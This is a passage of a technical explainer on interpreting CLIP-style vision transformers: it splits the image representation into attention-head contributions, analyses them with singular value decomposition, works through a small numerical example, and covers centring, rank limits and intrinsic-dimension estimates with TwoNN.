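# Explaining vision transformers by singular value decomposition of attention head outputs

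## How does a vision transformer's output split into contributions from its attention heads?

A vision transformer is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that other programs can use to classify the image or search for it. The network contains well over a hundred small units called attention heads. Each head adds a vector to a running total, and the output vector is close to the sum of these additions, so researchers can study one head at a time. They run many images through the network and collect the vectors that one head added. They then use singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of factoring a matrix, to get a short ranked list of the directions along which that head's vectors vary most.

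The more familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that mattered most to the output. Heatmaps are good for checking whether a network relied on the bird or on the water behind it. They do not show how the output depends on properties that have no particular place in the picture. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an object's size and shape as examples. Heatmaps also leave out how the network transforms the information on the way, as *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) points out. Directions for each head can show some of what heatmaps miss, provided that the output splits into contributions from the heads.

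### The network

A vision transformer first cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches. A linear projection turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the transformer adds to it a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The transformer then puts an extra token, the class token, in front of the others. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, and its final state represents the whole image.

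The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, including from the patches to the class token. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one hidden layer, then transforms each token separately. Each part adds its update to the tokens instead of overwriting them. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and the method depends on it.

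Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Model names such as ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-14 give the model's size (B for base, L for large, H for huge) and the width of a patch in pixels. A base model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. ViT-L-14 has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 in total.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Most of the evidence comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors in the same space. Training on batches of captioned images raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption, and lowers it between that image and the other captions in the batch. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them.

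A trained CLIP model can sort images into classes without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and the model encodes the sentence in the same space as the image. It then predicts the class whose sentence lies closest to the image. Researchers usually measure how much an intervention damages the model by its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Anything that an attention head adds to the image representation also lies in the shared space, so researchers can compare it with words.

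### Writing the output as a sum

Write x⁰ for the starting vector of the class token and xˡ for its state after layer l. Let aˡ be what the attention part of layer l adds to the class token, and mˡ what the MLP adds. Then each layer performs

xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Substituting this formula into itself, from the last layer L back to the first, gives

xᴸ = x⁰ + (a¹ + … + aᴸ) + (m¹ + … + mᴸ)

CLIP multiplies the final state by a learned matrix P, which carries it into the space shared with text. A matrix times a sum equals the sum of the separate products, so the image representation M is

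M = P x⁰ + Σₗ P aˡ + Σₗ P mˡ

There is one term for the input token, one for each attention layer and one for each MLP.

The attention terms split further. Every head computes a set of attention weights αᵢ, positive numbers that add up to one and fix how much the class token takes from each token i. It also has a value matrix, which compresses each token (from 1,024 numbers to 64 in ViT-L-14). In the textbook description, the layer then strings the outputs of all its heads together and multiplies the result by one large output matrix, which seems to mix the heads. It does not, and Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, go through the algebra. Cut the output matrix into blocks, one for each head. Multiplying the strung-together outputs by the whole matrix gives the same answer as multiplying each head's output by its own block and adding up. A head's value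 matrix and its output block then merge into a single value-output matrix W, and the attention layer becomes

aˡ = Σₕ Σᵢ αᵢˡʰ Wˡʰ zᵢˡ⁻¹

Here zᵢˡ⁻¹ is token i before layer l, h runs over the heads, and i runs over all the patches and the class token. The attention weights determine which tokens the information comes from, and the value-output matrix determines how the head transforms it. Elhage and colleagues developed this way of writing attention for language models in 2021, and researchers later applied it to vision transformers.

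Summing over the tokens, for one head in one layer, gives the head contribution:

cˡʰ = Σᵢ αᵢˡʰ P Wˡʰ zᵢˡ⁻¹

In ViT-L-14, each attention head contributes a vector of 768 numbers for each image. The full representation is the sum of 384 head contributions, 24 MLP terms and the term for the input token.

Summing over heads and layers while keeping i fixed instead gives a contribution for each position in the image, which Gandelsman and colleagues used to draw their own heatmaps. These heatmaps need some care to interpret because, by a late layer, token i also contains information that earlier attention layers mixed in from other parts of the image.

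The same split applies to predictions. A class score is the inner product of the image representation with the class's text vector, divided by the lengths of both vectors. The image vector's length is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. Leaving it out gives a sum of inner products, one for each term. The margin between two classes can therefore be split by head. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) rank heads by their contribution to this margin, which is the head's inner product with the predicted class minus its inner product with the rival class.

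The network is still nonlinear, even though its output can be written as a sum. The attention weights depend on the image through a softmax function, and a late head's input tokens depend on all the earlier layers. The sum describes only the last step of the computation, which adds vectors that have already been computed.

### The complication of layer normalisation

The derivation so far leaves out an operation that occurs throughout the network. Layer normalisation takes a vector x, subtracts the mean μ of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β to each coordinate:

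LN(x) = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The kind of vision transformer studied here normalises the input of every attention layer and every MLP. This changes zᵢ in the formula to LN(zᵢ), but the sum still holds because each head's output is added directly to the residual stream.

The final normalisation is harder to split between heads because it acts on the full sum, just before the projection P. Gentile and colleagues note that subtracting the mean is a projection, which is linear and so applies to each term separately. The difficulty is dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the whole sum, because it depends on every term. If every other term doubled in size, one head's share of the normalised output would fall by about half, even though its own output stayed the same.

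Gandelsman and colleagues deal with this by running the image through the network once and recording μ and σ. With those two numbers fixed, normalisation is only a rescaling and a shift. They absorb the rescaling into P and divide the shift equally among the attention terms. The terms then add up exactly to the model's output for that image. Each image has its own σ, so the split is exact only when the rescaling uses that image's value. An experimenter who alters a head's contribution after the split is still using the old scale, whereas a network without that head would compute a new one.

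Dividing the shift equally among the heads is a convention, and a fairly harmless one. In ViT-L-14 each head receives 1/384 of it. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, similarly divide the constant bias that an attention layer adds to its output equally among the layer's heads. SVD of the centred contributions begins by subtracting the average over the dataset, which removes anything that is the same for all images.

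### Direct effects, indirect effects and mean-ablation

Suppose a head in layer 5 responds to stripes. Its direct effect is the vector it adds to the class token, which stays in the residual stream and reaches the output. The head may also have an indirect effect by changing the tokens that later layers receive, and therefore what those layers compute. The sum contains only direct effects, so if a later head adds "zebra" because the layer 5 head responded to stripes, the whole contribution counts as the later head's.

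Researchers commonly use mean-ablation to measure how much a model relies on one of its parts. They replace the part's output with its average over a dataset and measure how far accuracy falls. This removes the information specific to each image but keeps the constant offset that later computations normally receive. Replacing the output with zero would remove the offset too. The choice may matter little in practice, since Yeo and colleagues found no difference between the two methods when they ablated heads to remove bias from CLIP.

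Where the replacement is made matters much more. Replacing a head's contribution in the final sum tests only its direct effect. Replacing its output while the network is running also lets later layers react, and they may compensate for the loss, which is known as self-repair. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) ablated all the neurons (hidden units) of the layer 9 MLP in OpenAI's ViT-B-32 in two ways. ImageNet accuracy was 52.3% when they replaced the activations inside the running network, but 29.6% when they replaced only what flows from the neurons through later attention heads and then directly to the output. They attribute the difference to self-repair. An ablation in the running network can therefore make a component look less important than it is.

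### The 2023 case for looking at late heads

The sum for ViT-L-14 has 409 terms, so it helps to know which ones carry the information. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this in 2023 on three models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. The models were trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. They replaced the direct effects of all the MLPs at once with their averages over the ImageNet validation set. In another run, they also replaced the terms in which the class token attends to itself.

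| Model | ImageNet accuracy, intact (%) | MLPs ablated (%) | MLPs and class-token terms ablated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.29 |

Replacing every MLP term with its average lowers accuracy by between one and about three percentage points. This is a small drop given that the MLPs make up a large part of the network, but it reflects only what they add to the output directly. Their 2024 paper describes these direct effects as close to constant from image to image, which explains why an average can replace them. The last column shows that the heads' useful output comes almost entirely from the patch tokens.

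Ablating the attention layers cumulatively, from the first layer upward, hardly changed ImageNet accuracy until only the last four attention layers were left. Accuracy dropped drastically when those were ablated too. In ViT-L-14, this narrows the search from 384 heads to 64, and much of the later work on CLIP studies only those 64. However, ImageNet accuracy measures how well the model names objects, so ablating a head that contributes information about lighting or the number of objects could have little effect on it.

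### Other models since then

Later work on CLIP models of similar size has found the same pattern. In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues found the largest direct effects in the last three of the twelve attention layers of OpenAI's ViT-B-32, which was trained on different data from the OpenCLIP models. Yeo and colleagues also found lower direct effects in earlier heads across three sizes of OpenCLIP. They left out the MLPs because of the 2023 result, so their work does not independently test what that result showed about MLPs.

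The number four may not apply to a much deeper CLIP model, ViT-bigG/14, which has 48 layers. Takatsuki and colleagues amplified the output of one head at a time in this model, replaced everything that later parts computed with values from a noise image to block indirect effects, and used an image generator to turn the resulting representation into a picture. Some of the heads whose pictures looked most like the input were well before the end, including one in layer 36. The demonstration used eight images, and because it amplified each head's output a hundredfold, it shows little about how large a head's contribution normally is. Ablating the heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to change the output more, with exceptions that the researchers suspect are due to self-repair.

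Outside CLIP, how concentrated the contributions are in late layers depends on the model. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) introduces a program that derives the same kind of sum automatically for other architectures, and reports the effect of mean-ablating layers in six models, starting from the last. The accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabeled images, fell to zero soon after the last few layers were ablated. The accuracy of the four models trained on ImageNet (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT) declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of their layers were ablated. Ablating MaxViT's last four layers barely reduced its accuracy.

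Their explanation is that training on ImageNet leads a model to store features useful for that test redundantly, in many layers. DINO supports this explanation because it was trained on ImageNet's images without the labels and still showed the gradual decline. But it is hard to separate the causes with only six models that differ in architecture, training method and data. The first few layers contributed little directly in all six, so it still makes sense to start from the last layer, but how far back to go has to be tested on each model. Balasubramanian and colleagues kept 65 components for DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, and 156 for MaxViT.

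An early layer can be important even if its direct effect is small. *First Attentions Last* (2025) reports that omitting the first attention layer of a base-size vision transformer reduced accuracy far more than omitting any later one except the last. The first layer's output matters because every later layer builds on it, and the sum of head contributions does not capture this indirect effect. An explanation based on late heads can therefore identify what those heads add to the representation, but not how the network arrived at it.

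Some heads' contributions to the sum make the model worse at a task. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) describes ablating each of the 144 heads of a base-size CLIP model in turn and measuring how well the model retrieved matching items. Some of the ablated models performed better than the original, and removing a single head raised average recall by up to 1.2%. This is one reason to distinguish the size of a contribution from its usefulness for a task.

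The head may also be too coarse a unit. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) extends the split to CLIP models whose image encoder is a convolutional network with a single attention layer at the end. Such a model has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so each head has to encode several. The last four layers of ViT-L-14 similarly have 64 heads in total for 1,000 ImageNet classes and many other concepts. However, the value-output matrix of each of those heads has rank 64, so each head's output can vary along 64 independent directions, which gives 4,096 directions across the four layers.

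## How does singular value decomposition turn a head's contributions into principal components?

The contributions of a head in ViT-L-14 can vary along 64 independent directions, and infinitely many sets of 64 axes could describe that space. SVD uses data to choose one set. Its first axis is the direction along which the head's contributions differ most from image to image. The second is the direction of greatest difference at right angles to the first, and so on until no variation is left. SVD ranks the directions only by how much the contributions vary along them, without regard to what the images show or what the model predicts.

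### The procedure

For one head, the steps are:

1. Run K images through the network and record the head contribution for each.
2. Store the contributions as the rows of a matrix C, the contribution matrix. In ViT-L-14 it has K rows and 768 columns.
3. Average the rows to get the mean contribution m, and subtract m from every row. The result is the centred matrix X.
4. Factor X into three matrices: X = U S Vᵀ.
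5. Read off the directions (the columns of V), the singular values (the diagonal of S) and the scores (the columns of U S).

Every matrix of real numbers has such a factorisation. The columns of V are the principal components, which are perpendicular unit vectors. In ViT-L-14, each is a vector of 768 numbers in the space where CLIP represents both images and text. S is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The columns of U are also perpendicular unit vectors, with one entry per image. Multiplying column j of U by sⱼ gives the images' scores on component j.

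Because VᵀV is the identity matrix, X V equals U S, so an image's score on component vⱼ is the inner product of vⱼ with the image's centred contribution. This inner product also gives scores for images that were not in X.

If a researcher keeps all the components, the factorisation loses nothing. Write tₖⱼ for the score of image k on component j. Then the image's contribution is

cₖ = m + tₖ₁v₁ + tₖ₂v₂ + …

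Explanations of a head usually keep only the first few terms. Basile and colleagues applied this approach to the heads of five large vision transformers, using 80,000 ImageNet training images sampled evenly across the classes.

In statistics, "principal components" often means the columns of scores, and the entries of V are called "loadings", as in *Flow‐directed PCA for monitoring networks*. Basile and colleagues use "principal components" for the directions.

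### Four images worked by hand

Suppose a head writes vectors of two numbers instead of 768, and four images give the centred contributions in the second column below.

| Image | Centred contribution | Score on first component | Score on second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0 |
| B | (−3, −3) | −4.24 | 0 |
| C | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| D | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1.41 |

The components come from the matrix XᵀX, which has one row and one column for each coordinate. Its diagonal entries are 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20, and its off-diagonal entries are 9 + 9 − 1 − 1 = 16:

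XᵀX = [20 16; 16 20]

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (36, 36), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (4, −4). Both vectors keep their direction, so they are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 36 and 4. The singular values are the square roots of these eigenvalues, 6 and 2. Dividing each vector by its length, √2, gives the principal components (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

For any X, substituting the singular value decomposition X = U S Vᵀ into XᵀX gives V S² Vᵀ, because UᵀU is the identity. The columns of V are therefore the eigenvectors of XᵀX, and the squared singular values are its eigenvalues.

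Dividing XᵀX by the number of images, K, gives the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the eigenvectors of this matrix. SVD of the centred matrix therefore gives the same directions as PCA, and the variance along component j is sⱼ²/K. In the example, the variances are 9 and 1. Some software divides by K − 1 instead, which changes every variance by the same factor.

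The explained variance of a component is its share of the total:

explained variance of component j = sⱼ² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

The first component explains 36/40 = 90% of the variance in the example, and the second explains 10%.

Without squaring, the singular values 6 and 2 would give shares of 75% and 25%, and some measures use these unsquared shares. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses unsquared shares p₁, p₂, … to calculate "effective rank", which is e raised to the power of their entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. It equals n when n singular values are equal and the rest are zero. For the four images it is about 1.75, and with squared shares it would be about 1.38. Effective rank and the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance are different measurements, even on the same head.

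Scores on different components are uncorrelated over the dataset because the columns of U are perpendicular, but they can still depend on each other. In the example, any image with a nonzero score on the first component scores zero on the second, so knowing one score helps predict the other. A head that responds either to animals or to vehicles, but never to both at once, could produce the same pattern. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, an explanatory post for interpretability researchers, therefore goes too far when it infers that the components "vary independently".

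### The best approximation of a given rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its rows need. Keeping the first r components and dropping the rest gives a matrix of rank r (or less, if X itself has lower rank). By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of rank r or below comes closer to X in total squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences over all images and coordinates. The error that remains is the sum of the squared singular values left out:

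smallest error = sᵣ₊₁² + sᵣ₊₂² + …

In the example, setting r = 1 keeps A and B exactly and replaces C and D with (0, 0), which gives an error of 4. Keeping only the horizontal coordinate of each image would give an error of 20.

The rows of a rank-r matrix lie in an r-dimensional subspace. For a given subspace, the closest such matrix to X comes from projecting each row of X onto it. This projection retains Σⱼ sⱼ²wⱼ of the total squared length, where wⱼ is the squared length of vⱼ after projection onto the same subspace. Each wⱼ is between 0 and 1, and they sum to r. The retained length is therefore greatest when wⱼ is 1 for the r largest singular values and 0 for the others, so v₁ to vᵣ span the best subspace.

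By the Eckart–Young theorem, no set of m directions can explain more of a head's variance than its first m principal components. This limit applies to the method of Gandelsman and colleagues, who look for the m text descriptions whose directions explain as much of the variance as possible. They note that this problem, unlike PCA, has no closed-form solution, so their algorithm picks descriptions greedily, one at a time. The text directions leave a larger error than principal components do, but they come with names.

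"Best" means only that the total squared error is smallest. Images C and D become identical in the rank-1 approximation, and whether this makes the model's predictions worse depends on how the model uses the difference between them.

### What happens without centring

The mean in the example was zero because the contributions were already centred. Now suppose that the head also adds (5, 5) for every image. The contributions become (8, 8), (2, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 6), and without the subtraction in step 3 the matrix to analyse is

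CᵀC = [120 116; 116 120]

Its eigenvalues are 236 and 4. The first direction is still (1, 1)/√2, but it now accounts for 236/240 = 98.3% of the total squared length. The mean contributes 200 of the 236, since each of the four images contains a copy of a vector with squared length 50, and differences between images contribute only 36. The 98.3% is therefore mostly due to the mean and is not the share of variance explained.

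The first direction stayed the same only because the mean happened to be parallel to it. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) proves that in this case the two decompositions differ only in the first singular value and the first column of U. A mean that points elsewhere can change the first direction. With a mean of (5, −5), the first uncentred direction would be (1, −1)/√2, along which the images vary least, and it would account for 85% of the squared length. With a mean of (10, 0), the first direction would be about two degrees from the horizontal axis, and neither direction would match a centred component.

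Discarding the first direction of uncentred data can replace centring only if that direction lines up with the mean and the data vary little along it. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) shows that the first direction does tend to line up with the mean. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) describes the case in which the shortcut works, where the second uncentred component is the same as the first centred one, the third uncentred component is the same as the second centred one, and so on. In the four-image example, the data vary most along the mean, so discarding the first direction would discard 90% of the variance.

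Some researchers deliberately leave out centring. Tian, Xu and Li (2025) keep the mean in *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch* because they want to measure total squared length. Apedo, Poreba and colleagues (2026) also use uncentred data in *SVD-Prune* and point out that their singular values therefore measure "spectral energy" instead of variance. A percentage of energy is not comparable with a percentage of variance unless the mean is close to zero.

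### The limit set by the head's width

The architecture alone sets an upper limit on the rank of a contribution matrix C. In ViT-L-14, a head's value matrix produces only 64 numbers for the class token, and fixed matrices map them into the 768-dimensional output space. So C = Z B, where each row of Z holds one image's 64 numbers and B is a fixed matrix with 64 rows and 768 columns. Every row of C is therefore a combination of the same 64 vectors, and at least 704 of the 768 possible singular values are zero for any dataset.

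Dividing the layer normalisation terms among heads can raise this limit by at most two, because each head's share of the bias and shift varies from image to image. A measured rank of 65 or 66 would therefore be an artefact of that division. The number of images also limits the rank. A centred matrix with K rows, one per image, has rank at most K − 1, so 50 images give at most 49 components.

A low rank is therefore informative only in comparison with 64. Gandelsman and colleagues describe approximating each head's 768-number output in a 60-dimensional subspace, which is a small reduction because the output could occupy at most about 64 dimensions to begin with. An approximation with five or ten components would be informative about the head, because the architecture does not force the rank to be that low.

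MLPs have no such bottleneck, because their hidden layer is wider than their output. In an OpenCLIP model of the same size, Basile and colleagues needed between 458 and 494 components to explain 99% of the variance of each of the last four MLPs, several times the maximum for a head.

Other matrices in the network have a similar limit. For example, the product of a head's query and key weights, which determine its attention weights, has a rank no greater than the head's width. *SVD-Attention* (2026) starts from this limit and examines how much of the available rank real inputs use. The same question is worth asking about a head's contributions.

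### Choices that change the components

Two researchers can run the same five steps on the same head and get different components, because "the head's output" can mean several things.

The result of SVD depends on where the head's output is measured. A researcher could analyse the 64 numbers inside the head, the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, or that vector after the final normalisation and projection. Fixed matrices link the three, but matrices generally stretch some directions more than others, which can change the singular values. If the output weights in the four-image example multiplied everything along (1, −1) by four and left everything along (1, 1) unchanged, the singular values would be 6 and 8 instead of 6 and 2, and the ranking of the components would reverse. Only a matrix that preserves lengths and angles, such as a rotation, keeps the singular values the same.

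For language models, Wang and colleagues express the variance of an attention layer's output along any direction as the variance of the heads' raw outputs along a matching direction times the square of how much the output weights stretch that direction. In the models they studied, the output weights compressed the raw outputs into fewer dimensions. Some of the apparent structure in a head's responses to images can therefore come from the output weights. Gentile and colleagues study the weights alone by applying SVD to the value-output matrix without any images.

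In CLIP, the directions share a space with text only after the final projection, so it is practical to measure there, as both Gandelsman and colleagues and Basile and colleagues do. In ViT-L-14, this projection also shrinks vectors from 1,024 numbers to 768, which erases at least 256 directions of the residual stream. An SVD before the projection would count variation along those directions, even though that variation cannot reach the output directly.

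A head updates every token, so the rows of the matrix could come from the patch tokens instead of the class token. Basile and colleagues compared the two for OpenCLIP's large model on ImageNet and found them similar for many heads. In the last four layers, they differed most for head 8 of layer 22, which responds to letters. The first component from the class token matches descriptions of letters, while the first from the patch tokens matches descriptions of patterns, and letters become clear only in the second. The class token's rows are the right choice for explaining the output because only they are contributions to the image representation. Patch tokens are more relevant to what later layers receive.

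A layer's total attention output can have a much higher rank than a single head's, because 16 heads with 64 dimensions each could together fill all 1,024 dimensions of the residual stream. Wang and colleagues still found that attention outputs in language models had an effective rank of only about 60% of the full width, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. They suggest that the heads' subspaces overlap. Their result doesn't show whether vision transformers have the same gap.

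The components of a layer are also harder to trace back to individual heads. For two heads with contributions a and b, the covariance of the sum is

Cov(a + b) = Cov(a) + Cov(b) + Cov(a, b) + Cov(b, a)

The last two terms can be negative. For example, if one head adds a vector whenever an image shows stripes and another subtracts the same vector, stripes disappear from the layer's components even though both heads respond to them. A separate SVD of each head would find stripes in both, but would not show that the two contributions cancel.

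The SVD can be computed once for the whole dataset or separately for each image. A dataset-level SVD finds one set of directions for all the images, so a component means the same thing in every image. A per-image SVD uses the tokens of a single image as its rows and finds a separate set of directions for each image. It needs patch tokens, because a single class token would give a matrix with only one row.

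*SVD-ViT* (Murata and Hotta, 2026) uses the per-image form. It factors the matrix of all tokens for one image and arranges each column of U in the shape of the patch grid to make a heatmap. On photographs of birds, the leading heatmaps tended to cover the bird. In deeper layers, isolated patches with very large values sometimes dominated the leading components, and a complex background could do the same. Murata and Hotta also used the leading columns of U to build tokens that replace the class token, and retrained the network. With the new tokens inserted after layer 11, accuracy on the bird dataset rose from 84.50% to 86.74%, compared with 84.64% for a network given eight class tokens. These components show where the tokens vary within an image, unlike the components of a head over a dataset, which show how the head distinguishes one image from another.

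Apedo and colleagues also use U from a per-image SVD, but to discard tokens. They sum the squares of each token's entries in the leading columns of U and keep the tokens with the highest sums. This lets a model that answers questions about images work with 16 image tokens instead of 576.

Results for a single image can differ greatly from results for a whole dataset. Tian and colleagues counted the directions needed to retain 95% of the squared length of the final layer's tokens for 99% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

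| Model | Token width | Separate directions for each image | One shared set of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large, trained with labels | 1,024 | 39 | 694 |
| ViT-Large, DINOv2 | 1,024 | 93 | 813 |
| ViT-Base, CLIP | 768 | 60 | 502 |
| ViT-Large, CLIP | 1,024 | 89 | 713 |

Each image's tokens lie close to a small subspace, but that subspace changes from one image to the next. As the table shows, a dataset can therefore need hundreds of directions even if each image needs a few dozen, so features that are low-rank within every image may not be low-rank across the dataset. Part of this difference comes from the method, since an image with 196 patches can never need more than 196 directions. The table also covers full tokens, after every head and MLP has added to them. For a single head, the difference cannot be this large because the head's width limits both numbers to about 64.

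### What SVD leaves undetermined

Even after all these choices, some features of the answer are arbitrary, starting with the sign of each component. Replacing (1, 1)/√2 with (−1, −1)/√2 and flipping the signs of the scores gives the same matrix, and different software may return either version. A high positive score has no special meaning until someone fixes a convention, such as making the largest score positive. A comparison between components from two runs should ignore the sign, for instance by taking the absolute value of their inner product.

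The other arbitrary feature appears when two singular values are equal. The data then determine the plane that the two components span, but not the components' directions within it. If images C and D in the example were (3, −3) and (−3, 3), both singular values would be 6 and XᵀX would be 36 times the identity. Any pair of perpendicular directions would then be a valid answer, including the horizontal and vertical axes or the two diagonals.

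Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties cause a similar problem. If C and D were (2.9, −2.9) and (−2.9, 2.9), the singular values would be 6 and 5.8, and a slightly different sample of images could swap the two components or blend them. The components rotate by an angle of roughly the size of the change in the covariance matrix divided by the gap between their variances. When two neighbouring components have nearly equal singular values, interpreting them together is safer than naming each one separately.

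More directions share a singular value of zero than any other value. Some software returns 768 directions for a head in ViT-L-14, but about 700 of them have a singular value of zero and are arbitrary vectors that span the space the head never uses.

### Computing it for many images

One head's contribution matrix for 80,000 images and 768 columns takes a manageable 246 megabytes or so in single precision, but the 384 heads of ViT-L-14 would need about 94 gigabytes. The usual solution is to avoid storing the matrix. Tian and colleagues process the images in turn and add each one's share to a running total of XᵀX, whose size depends only on the number of columns.

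With centring, the program keeps two running totals for each head, the sum of the contributions and the sum of their outer products ccᵀ (with c as a column). At the end it computes

covariance = (1/K) Σₖ cₖcₖᵀ − m mᵀ

For the uncentred example, the first term is [30 29; 29 30] and the second is [25 25; 25 25]. Their difference is [5 4; 4 5], which has eigenvalues 9 and 1. Multiplying these by K = 4 and taking square roots gives back the singular values 6 and 2. Each head now needs only a 768 × 768 matrix, so all 384 heads take about 0.9 gigabytes. Several machines can also process different images and add up their totals afterwards.

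The covariance matrix gives V and S but not U, so finding the scores requires either a second pass through the images or stored contributions for the images of interest. If the mean is a thousand times larger than the typical variation, the two terms in the formula agree in about their first six digits. Single precision holds only about seven, so their difference is inaccurate. Double precision solves this, as does subtracting a rough estimate of the mean from every contribution at the start, since a constant offset doesn't affect the covariance.

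A randomised SVD is another option when only the leading components matter. It multiplies the data by a thin random matrix, which with high probability preserves the dominant directions, and then factors the much smaller result. Murata and Hotta use it because their network runs an SVD for every image it processes. Analysing a head takes only one SVD for the whole dataset, and an exact eigendecomposition of a 768 × 768 matrix is fast.

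## How many components does a head use, and are they the same on other images?

Over a large enough dataset, the output of a head in a large vision transformer usually varies at least slightly along all 64 of the directions available to it. The number of components the head "uses" therefore depends on how much of the variation they have to cover. Basile and colleagues counted the components needed to cover 99% of the variance for every head of five ViT-Large models on their 80,000 ImageNet images. The models were OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP, BLIP (another model trained on images and text), DINOv2, and a vision transformer trained to predict class labels.

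On average, the first component explained about 50% of a head's variance in the early layers and about 10% in the late layers. The mean across all 64 components is 1.6%, so even in the late layers the first component explained about six times as much variance as an average one. The number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance kept rising with depth in all five models.

The 99% count depends mostly on the small components, so it is a poor measure of how much the leading ones explain. For example, if a head's first component explains 50% of the variance and the other 63 share the rest equally, the head needs 63 components to reach 99%. If the first component explains only 10% and the others still share the rest equally, the head needs 64.

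A later experiment in the same study used a lower threshold, which gives a more useful number. Basile and colleagues kept only the components that explain 90% of each head's variance on ImageNet, and trained one weight for each. OpenCLIP's 384 heads needed about 13,200 weights, or about 34 components per head. The average was about 36 in OpenAI's CLIP and 22 in BLIP. These averages cover all layers, so late heads probably need more and early heads fewer. By this measure, a typical CLIP head uses about half of its available directions, which is a moderate reduction.

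### Nonlinear dimension and how TwoNN estimates it

A head can need many components even if only a few things about the images change its output. Points on a circle differ only in their angle, but PCA needs two equal components to describe them. The gap is much larger for the curve whose 64 coordinates are cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, and so on up to cos 32t and sin 32t. A single number, t, determines each point on this curve, but if t is spread evenly between 0 and 2π, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so PCA needs all 64 components to explain 99% of the variance.

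The intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe the data, even if the data lie on a curved surface. Basile and colleagues estimated it with TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours"), a method from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues' *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). TwoNN uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and second-nearest neighbour, r₂.

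Suppose that the data have d dimensions and are spread evenly around some point. Draw a ball around that point that just reaches its second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is the volume of a smaller ball divided by the volume of the whole one, and volume grows as the d-th power of the radius. So for any μ of 1 or more,

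P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ⁻ᵈ

On a line, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. On a plane a quarter of them do, and in ten dimensions about one in a thousand. The formula doesn't depend on the density of the points, so the density only needs to be roughly constant as far as the second-nearest neighbour.

To estimate d, TwoNN calculates the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ for every point and sorts the ratios. Let F(μ) be the share of points with a ratio of at most μ. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

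−log(1 − F(μ)) = d log μ

and d is therefore the slope of a straight line through the origin. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest 10% of ratios when they fit the line, because a few extreme values can distort it. They tested the method on 2,500 points from a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, and got 2.01. A linear method has to use the third dimension as well, because the roll extends into it.

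The TwoNN estimate for attention heads rose through the first half of the network and fell towards the last few layers, while the linear count kept rising. The two were close in the early layers and far apart in the late ones. Basile and colleagues conclude that the outputs of early heads are nearly flat, while those of late heads lie on curved surfaces.

Their measurements show a wide gap in MLPs, where no 64-dimensional bottleneck limits the linear count. The table gives the values for the last MLP in each model.

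| Model | Output width | Components for 99% of variance | TwoNN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 768 | 474 | 17.6 |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 768 | 533 | 19.5 |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 917 | 15.4 |
| ViT trained with labels | 1,024 | 922 | 19.1 |
| BLIP | 256 | 184 | 16.0 |

The linear counts differ by a factor of five, partly because the outputs have different widths. The TwoNN estimates all lie between 15 and 20.

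### Does the gap mean that the data are curved?

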